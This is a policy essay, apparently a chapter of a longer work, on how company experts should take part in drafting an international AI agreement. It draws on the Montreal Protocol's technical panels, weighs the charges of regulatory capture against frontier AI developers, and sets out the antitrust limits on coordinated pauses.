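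TEAP has about 18 to 22 members and five technical committees, which cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a pesticide), medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration. About half the experts should come from developing countries. Governments nominate TEAP's members and appoint them for up to four years at a time, while each committee's co-chairs choose its other members. All serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or a government. They meet without observers and write their reports by consensus, but must reflect minority views in them.

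Industry can hold many seats under these rules. UNEP's *Refrigeration TOC Members* publishes a declaration of interests for each of the refrigeration committee's 42 members, and 15 of them list a manufacturer or chemical producer as their affiliation, including Daikin, Trane, Danfoss and Haier. These affiliations understate the committee's ties to industry. A Danish consultant on the committee declares long-term contracts with Danfoss, Daikin and the refrigerant maker Chemours, as well as about $55,000 of Danfoss shares. A Chinese professor advises air-conditioner manufacturers, and two industry associations pay the travel expenses of one of the four co-chairs.

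Members' disclosure forms are public, which is not true of most advisory bodies. But members fill them in inconsistently. A Chemours employee declares a proprietary interest in the substances under review and leaves the line about funding blank, while an employee of Orbia, another fluorochemical producer, declares no such interest. A Carrier executive answers that they own no shares in an interested company, then lists Carrier stock further down. An AI panel would need someone to check its members' forms.

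### When an expert has to step aside

The current conflict-of-interest rules date from 2012. In UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, governments called it essential to avoid "even the appearance of any conflict" between members' interests and their duties. A committee with 15 company employees will always have that appearance, so they can't have meant this literally. In practice, the rules rely on disclosure, balance between members, and recusal from part of the work.

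A conflict of interest is a current interest that a reasonable person would expect to significantly impair a member's objectivity, or that gives somebody an unfair advantage. This excludes strong opinions, past interests that can no longer affect a member's judgment, and jobs a member might apply for one day, but includes pending job applications. Members declare their interests every year and report material changes within 30 days.

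A member with a conflict of interest may have to withdraw from both the discussion and the decision, or only from the decision. The panel can still ask them questions. This is sensible because it lets the panel use the member's knowledge without giving them a say in the outcome.

Forcing unwilling members of the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to recuse themselves takes the agreement of three-quarters of the other members, or 15 of 19 on a panel of 20. Dismissing a member takes two-thirds of the panel, or 14 of 20. An AI panel should make recusal easier than dismissal, or give recusal decisions to somebody outside the panel.

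Secrecy would cause more trouble for AI than it has for refrigeration. A member may keep an interest undisclosed for reasons of commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. None of the 42 refrigeration members declared that they had withheld anything. Suppose an engineer from Northgate, the invented incumbent, sits on a panel choosing between limits of 10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP, and Northgate secretly plans a training run of 1.5×10^26. The engineer would have to reveal the plan or take no part in choosing the limit. That is the right result, but it could exclude several of the best-informed people from the most important discussion.

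### How the panel judged exemption requests

Exemptions are the hardest test of TEAP's advice because they are worth money to particular companies. Under criteria from 1992, governments could exempt a use as "essential" only if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. Methyl bromide, a pesticide farmers used to fumigate soil, got its own criteria in 1997. A government had to show that losing it would cause significant market disruption and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee reviewed each request and recommended an amount, and the treaty's members then decided.

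Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, apart from exempted uses. The United States won an exemption for about 35 percent of its 1991 level that year, much of it for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The exemption had shrunk to about 1 percent by 2016, the last year it covered strawberries.

Scholars draw different lessons from industry's involvement. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the technical panels with much of the treaty's success, because their industry experts found ways to replace the chemicals faster than negotiators had thought possible. Brian Gareau's *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) is much more critical and describes how the interests of California's strawberry growers slowed the phaseout of methyl bromide. Gareau's case concerns governments as much as the committee, because the United States made the requests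 and the treaty's members approved them.

Both accounts can be right, because companies that could sell or adopt a substitute had a reason to show that it worked, while growers with no cheap substitute had a reason to show that none did. The growers also held most of the evidence about their own costs. Anyone judging such claims needs to know the users well. A co-chair of the methyl bromide committee reports having worked with them, in a declaration in UNEP's *TEAP Members*.

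Under a cap on training, AI developers would be more like the growers than the refrigerant makers, because they have no substitute for a frontier model to sell. Drafters should be wary of exempting training that is "economically necessary", since the developers would supply the figures and a panel would struggle to refute them. An allowance set in advance to shrink each year would leave less to argue about.

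### AI panels and where company staff sit

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not join, and every member must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Company employees are eligible, but at most two members could work for the same developer.

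The UN panel summarizes existing research once a year. It is not allowed to prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. It could inform negotiators, but it has no mandate to draft a threshold. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it would probably resist giving the panel a role in a treaty.

Companies have a smaller role in writing the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 independent experts who write it, and about 30 governments have nominated people to advise them. The writers have full discretion over the content. Company staff have commented on drafts as outside reviewers, but readers can't see which comments changed the text.

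The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest AI precedent for writing an annex, because it turned broad legal duties into detailed instructions. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, ran four working groups and drafted the text. Around 1,000 people and organizations took part. Model developers could comment like other participants, and the chairs also met them in separate workshops during the drafting.

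The workshops made sense because the developers would have to follow the code and knew which tests they could run. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access. Publishing a full record of each workshop would have answered much of this complaint, because other participants could then have challenged what the developers told the chairs.

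Helping to draft the code did not commit a company to sign it. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company can help shape a voluntary text and then decline to follow it. This would be harder under a treaty, because the company's government would have to enforce it.

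In the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, companies hold all the seats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance that a panel could use as evidence, but a negotiator should read it as the industry's agreed position.

| Body | Who controls the text | Place of company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal refrigeration committee | Members, by consensus | Full members, with recusal |
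| UN scientific panel | 40 appointed experts | Eligible, at most two per company |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers | Reviewers |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs | Participants, with separate workshops |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | In charge |

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now want to write standards through a new body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had modeled the testing body in his July plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for top technical staff and enough computing.

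The plan originally included the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Other companies had also objected. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

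On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of the plan outside The Information comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of its reporting. The authority would:

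- support testing by outsiders before a model's release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- accredit auditors;
- set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment.

As of those reports, the companies had not settled who could join, whether the authority would run tests itself, how it would divide the work with the US government's testing center, or what enforcement powers, if any, it would have. 李 adds that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Companies outside the founding group could therefore face rules they had no part in writing. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming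 a "cartel".

In October the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) says the commitment sets out a path toward self-regulation, and welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

The comparison with FINRA makes the current plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA can also fine its members or expel them from the business. A body without government oversight would have none of this legal backing. Drawing on the history of finance, Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026) argues that self-regulators can do a narrow job but can't replace public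 oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was more open to a FINRA-style regulator, but argued that its success would depend on its design.

The authority would also need conflict-of-interest rules. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the government's testing center. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both know the subject very well, but METR evaluates the founding companies, and the Montreal rules would require Christiano to declare his board seat.

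### If a treaty refers to its standards

Citing the authority's standards would save treaty drafters years of work. But if a treaty required every developer to test its models "in accordance with the Authority's current standard", the authority could change every country's obligations by editing its own document. For example, if a new edition doubled the tests for models with published weights, Openfield, the smaller invented rival, would have to pay for the extra tests. So would DeepSeek, even though China would have had no say in the change.

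Citing a dated edition would prevent this, but its tests might be obsolete within a year. The EU found a better compromise for accounting. A private board writes international accounting standards, and listed European companies have to use a new standard only after the EU adopts it. Under a treaty, each new edition could likewise take effect only after member governments had approved it, on the advice of a panel that the authority's founders didn't control. Governments would have to vote more often, but they would keep the final decision.

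Even with that safeguard, Beijing would probably reject a text written by three American companies that compete with its own. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on in such a body. Drafters could instead use a government's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to work with companies and others to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute doesn't intend to impose requirements. Many of the same engineers would probably contribute, but a public body would decide which of its conclusions to publish.

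### Four ways to use a company's expert

| Role | What the panel gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | Current knowledge in every discussion | One company can hold up a consensus |
| Member who steps aside on some questions | The same knowledge, without a vote on the company's own interests | Members hide conflicts, or too few experts remain |
| Witness only | Answers from companies, decisions by others | The panel doesn't know what to ask |
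| Reviewer with published comments | Claims that rivals and academics can check | Secrets stay out, and large companies send the most comments |

A panel might have to decide whether discarded reinforcement-learning attempts should count toward a threshold. A full member from Northgate could explain how many attempts developers discard and how they log them, but could also resist any wording that put Northgate's next model above the threshold. If the panel worked by consensus, it might accept a weaker text just to finish.

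The Northgate engineer could give the same explanation as a witness and then leave. But a panel of outsiders might never ask whether developers could avoid counting the discarded attempts by moving them into a separate "data generation" project. The best argument for letting some company experts sit through the discussions is that an insider would probably think of this at once.

Published comments would help catch selective answers. If Northgate claimed that logging every attempt was impossible, an engineer at Openfield could reply that their team had set it up in a week. Where exact figures can't be published, a company could give them to the panel in confidence and publish a summary that others could challenge.

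Recusal seems the best default, but the Montreal Protocol's rules would need changes. They work best when one member has an interest that the others lack. The refrigeration industry has many companies, some of which sell competing chemicals, so their experts can correct each other. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and all of them might gain from a higher threshold. If every company expert shared that interest, no one's conflict would stand out, and perhaps no one would step aside.

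A treaty could therefore let company employees help define terms and design measurements, but bar them all from deciding numerical limits and exemptions. It could also cap their share of the seats at about a quarter, with no more than one per company, and reserve the co-chair posts for people without a current financial interest. The remaining members would need access to large computing clusters and a budget for their own experiments, so that they know enough to decide without the employees' help.

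## Whether calls for regulation amount to regulatory capture

Barring company employees from decisions about limits would reduce one kind of influence over an agreement. Some critics make the broader charge that frontier developers, and Anthropic in particular, ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. If they are right, negotiators should be suspicious of developers' calls for regulation as well as the wording they propose.

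Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. In the AI debate, some people say the big developers seek capture through strict rules that keep competitors out, while others say they seek it through weak rules that leave them alone.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation that is run mainly for their benefit. He thought a powerful industry would usually ask the state to keep out new competitors, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. A later assessment in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, says that Stigler's central claim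 goes too far.

The board decided whether the public needed another airline, while the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, checks whether aircraft are safe. Treaty drafters could follow the safety model by letting a secretariat refuse a training run only because it is dangerous, not because enough companies are already training models. A cap on total training would be harder to keep neutral, since somebody would have to divide the allowance among companies. Such divisions don't always favor the largest companies, however. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.

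In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. In the earlier example, a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. Northgate, the invented incumbent with revenue of $50 billion, would gain little by taking customers from Openfield, whose revenue is only $100 million. But if low-priced rivals like Openfield keep Northgate's prices down, and the rule weakened them enough for Northgate to charge 1 percent more without losing customers, Northgate would gain $500 million a year.

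Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, describes the alliances that can form behind such rules. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them closed because that increased demand for their illegal liquor. When the phrase is applied to AI, safety advocates are usually the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. But the other side can form the same kind of alliance, between researchers who value openness and investors who would profit from lighter rules. In either case, the fact that some supporters would profit doesn't prove the principled supporters wrong.

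A rule can also protect both the public and large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The 2010 banking reforms were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business.

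A benefit to a company therefore doesn't show capture by itself. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily: "plausibility, however, lies quite a distance from proof." Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come around to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it only shows what one interested lawyer predicted.

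Carpenter and Moss are just as critical of statistical shortcuts. Two economists found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called this "predation by regulation". Such a finding can show who lost, but not why the government wrote the rules.

Capture is hard to prove because an accuser has to show both that the outcome harms the public interest and that industry influence caused it. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. For an AI agreement, a practical substitute would be to compare each clause with what independent experts would have written from the same facts. If the final clause is weaker or more exclusionary and a company asked for the change, that company should have to justify it.

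### The accusation

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

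Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks expected a new agency to create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. On a podcast that Sacks cohosts, the investor Gavin Baker had complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder. Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that loses the industry customers and data-center sites also hurts itself. Such warnings would work as a capture strategy only if the company's rivals suffered more.

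Advocates of open-weight models argue more narrowly that if governments require approval before release, customers may come to trust only approved closed models. This could happen even if the developers of closed models have no dishonest intent.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but says that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also thinks evaluators working inside the company would be either well paid by people invested in its success or outmatched by its staff. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, which answers part of this objection, but evaluators without comparable resources may still be outmatched.

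Sacks and Karpf want governments to do nearly opposite things. Sacks opposes a new regulator, while Karpf wants public authorities to enforce the law more aggressively and stop letting the industry shape its own rules. A negotiator persuaded by Karpf would write a stricter agreement with less help from Anthropic.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the analysts and former government evaluators who spoke to the AP in September suspected the companies of seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could help them do so. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as military uses of AI.

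Shoker's point matters for the scope of an agreement. If developers supply most of the ideas, the text may cover future superintelligence thoroughly but include little about the uses for which they already sell their systems. That would be a form of capture even if every clause were sensible.

### The replies

Amodei's main defense is that the rules Anthropic supports fall hardest on companies like his. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. In August 2026 he said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones.

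This is a good answer to the charge about startups, though it's weaker for companies that are too large for an exemption but much smaller than Anthropic. Most startups that buy Anthropic's models don't compete with it, so the relevant startups are those that train or adapt their own models.

The second reply is that employees want regulation too. Many signed the July statement on pacing anonymously, so they gain no public credit for it, which is decent evidence that their concern is sincere. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a rule, because many employees own shares in their company and would benefit if the rule weakened competitors.

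Some developers have also taken on burdens that no law required. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier company refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and that this cost it significant revenue, though he gave no figure. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any other developer was required to.

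However, a company that voluntarily adopts a costly practice and then asks for a law requiring it could be acting from self-interest or sincerity. The law would cost the company almost nothing more and force its rivals to catch up, but a sincere company would also want the law so that less careful rivals couldn't undercut it. Support for a duty the company doesn't yet meet would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposal for an agency that could block Anthropic's own releases is closer to that kind of support.

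Kahn replies more generally by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants, which have to follow food-safety and labor rules. Large chains probably find this easier, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, since opening a restaurant doesn't take a cluster of 50,000 chips. Still, it shows that a regulated industry can stay competitive, and that the public may reasonably accept some loss of competition in exchange for safety.

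### Lobbying and election money

The last reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that much of the industry spends heavily against regulation. Most of the recent election money came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

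| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, and Amodei personally ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favor |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then lost a South Carolina race on which it had spent $4.8 million, more than on any other competitive general-election race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Altman said that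 month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Sledge adds that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI developers and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180 million. The figure covers gifts to political groups on both sides, so it is larger than the amount the super PACs spent on races.

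Lobbying budgets have also grown. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Google spent about $6.5 million over the half-year and Microsoft about $5 million.

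Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. That is more than Anthropic and OpenAI together had spent in six months, though Meta also lobbies on many other issues besides AI. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Public First's spending for Bores disproves the claim, made by an advocate quoted in the same report, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

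The reply is therefore correct that the industry is divided. Anthropic has paid to support rules that other developers and investors have paid to stop. But a divided industry can still produce capture, because one part of it may get the rules it wants. OpenAI's position is also complicated, because it endorsed the July statement on pacing while its president, Brockman, was among the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation.

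This money could affect an international agreement through the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Opponents have to persuade only 34 of 100 senators, so blocking a treaty could be much cheaper than passing one.

### How companies influence policy

Election spending is easy to count, but it may not be the most effective way for AI companies to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society about how the industry exerts influence. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

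The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel at the time, though the 2026 elections have probably changed that. Treaty annexes consist largely of technical details, and one former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about such details, where they know far more than officials do.

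Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees didn't believe the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

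The study is nearly three years old, and some of its reasoning is out of date. One expert said developers weren't yet seeking protection from competition because they hadn't successfully commercialized their products. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to figures Kahn cites, so it now has a business to protect.

The economist's point about billion-dollar runs has weakened too. A $20 million compliance cost adds only 2 percent to the cost of such a run. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a rival could match that run two years later for about $28 million, and the same compliance cost would add more than 70 percent. If the compute threshold stayed fixed, the cheaper run would probably be exempt. Safety may require lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but that would also bring these cheaper competitors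 back under the rule. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is therefore consistent with both a concern for safety and a wish to burden competitors.

Other researchers disagree about how worried to be. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that other groups, such as lawyers and teachers, will press an AI regulator to protect their jobs. Both papers can be right, since a company that didn't ask for a barrier may still defend one that benefits it.

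### Chinese rivals and smaller American ones

Anthropic's support for export controls is the clearest case in which its policy advice would hurt competitors. Amodei argued in 2025 that selling American chips to China was a greater danger to US leadership than any state AI law. That December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on China (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra, 2025).

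Chip controls cost Anthropic very little. Nvidia loses sales, Chinese developers lose access, and American developers may find it easier to buy chips. Supporting the controls is therefore much weaker evidence of sincerity than refusing Chinese customers, which costs Anthropic its own revenue. The security argument for the controls may still be correct, and senators with no stake in Anthropic make it too.

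The conflict of interest would become serious if negotiators considered a trade, such as more chips for China in return for inspections of its data centers. Such a deal might be the only way to get China to agree. Anthropic could give useful advice on how much the extra chips would speed up Chinese training, but it would also be advising on how well to equip its competitors. Nvidia would have the opposite incentive. Negotiators should ask both companies for facts and ask someone else whether to make the deal.

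Smaller developers have complained about a framework for testing frontier models that the Trump administration completed in August 2026. Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House but chose not to publish the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that developers can voluntarily submit a closed model for up to 30 days of review before release. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that decide which models the framework covers.

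Excluding open-weight models from the framework could help smaller developers by leaving them with fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers came to prefer models that the government had reviewed. Companies that hadn't seen the text couldn't tell which was more likely. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

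There is little evidence that the large developers wrote the framework. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before the briefing. They had an indirect advantage, because officials expected the framework to resemble tests already under way. Secrecy is the more lasting problem, since outsiders can't compare a hidden text with what companies asked for. International negotiators could avoid this by publishing drafts with the companies' written submissions, leaving out only real security secrets.

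The government had also acted against Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend two models until July 1, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). Anthropic itself had spent years recommending export controls for chips.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic didn't control the federal government in June, but much weaker evidence about state legislatures or a future treaty body, where the company might have more influence. The order also gives developers an honest reason to want clear rules, because a published procedure would be easier to plan for than a sudden ban.

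### Four tests

Motives are hard to prove, so negotiators should look at what a company does when its interests conflict with its stated principles. They can ask whether it supports rules that would hurt it, whether it tries to spare smaller firms from fixed costs, who it wants to certify compliance, and whether it keeps its position once a text becomes binding. The table applies these tests to the records of three companies so far.

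| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that hurt the company | Asked for an agency that could block its releases, but in 2024 asked California to drop a new regulator | Welcomed federal standards, but opposed SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Fixed costs for smaller firms | Supported SB 53's $500 million exemption, after suggesting about $100 million | Would regulate only the most powerful models | Said SB 1047's legal risks would prevent open releases |
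| Who may certify | Is helping to found a body that would accredit auditors | Is helping to found the same body | Its chief executive advised Trump against the idea |
| Position on binding text | Endorsed SB 53 after legislators removed its audits | Asked California to accept other commitments as compliance with SB 53 | Refused to sign the EU's code, which helps show compliance with binding law |

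On the first two tests, Anthropic's record doesn't much resemble that of Stigler's airlines, though its requests have become stricter over time and the strictest haven't yet been tested in law. OpenAI's record better fits the worry about weak rules, especially given Brockman's donations. Meta shows no sign of wanting barriers against smaller firms. It has mostly resisted duties for itself, and that resistance could also lead to capture if it succeeded at the public's expense.

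Of Anthropic's and OpenAI's activities, the planned standards body raises the most concern about regulatory capture, because its founders could decide who is qualified to audit them and their competitors. The two companies could reduce this concern by giving a government or an independent board the final say over which auditors the body accredits before it opens. If they refused, negotiators would have a good reason not to accept the body's certificates as proof of compliance.

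## Antitrust limits on joint action

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even well-meant ones. Frontier developers can usually jointly ask a government for a rule. If they agree among themselves to follow the same rule, their customers can sue them, as four did in September 2026.

### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove that there was an agreement. Northgate, the invented incumbent, doesn't break section 1 by delaying a model for three months because its own tests went badly, even if its rivals then make the same choice for their own reasons. But if Northgate and two rivals promise each other a three-month delay, that is an agreement, whether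 or not it is written down or kept secret.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include fixing prices and limiting output. They weigh most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason":

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by keeping better products off the market.
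2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a product more useful to customers.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

If Northgate and its rivals say they needed the three months to fix a security flaw, the plaintiff could reply that sharing the fix did not require them to agree on release dates.

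AI developers might not get the chance to argue this. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause would look like rivals agreeing to hold back their products. A court that saw the pause as a limit on output would condemn it outright.

If the companies lost an antitrust suit, their customers could recover three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year-long slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They would have lost $240 million, so the award would be $720 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

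### Why safety is a weak defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's ethics code, which barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held, without examining whether this was true, that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a company can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

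This makes pacing harder to defend, because the main argument for it is that competition pushes developers to move too fast. The ruling leaves more room for safety measures that help competition work. For example, developers could agree on a common test of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, which would help customers compare models.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

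An agreement to slow down can also make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. A court would want assurance that an AI slowdown didn't similarly free developers from competing on safety.

### Asking governments for rules

Companies have much more freedom when they petition a government. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint attempts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to harm competitors. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to joint attempts to influence public officials. Large coal companies and a miners' union had asked the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to pay.

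Under this *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, Northgate and its largest rivals could jointly ask American negotiators for a low compute threshold, even if they hoped it would ruin Openfield, their smaller competitor. The doctrine doesn't protect a sham, in which companies use a government procedure to harass a competitor without caring about the result. Courts tolerate false statements less in proceedings that resemble a trial than in political lobbying, so developers should be careful with any figures they give to a licensing agency.

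The doctrine also doesn't protect every way of putting pressure on a government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. Frontier developers likewise couldn't safely agree to withhold their models until governments signed a treaty.

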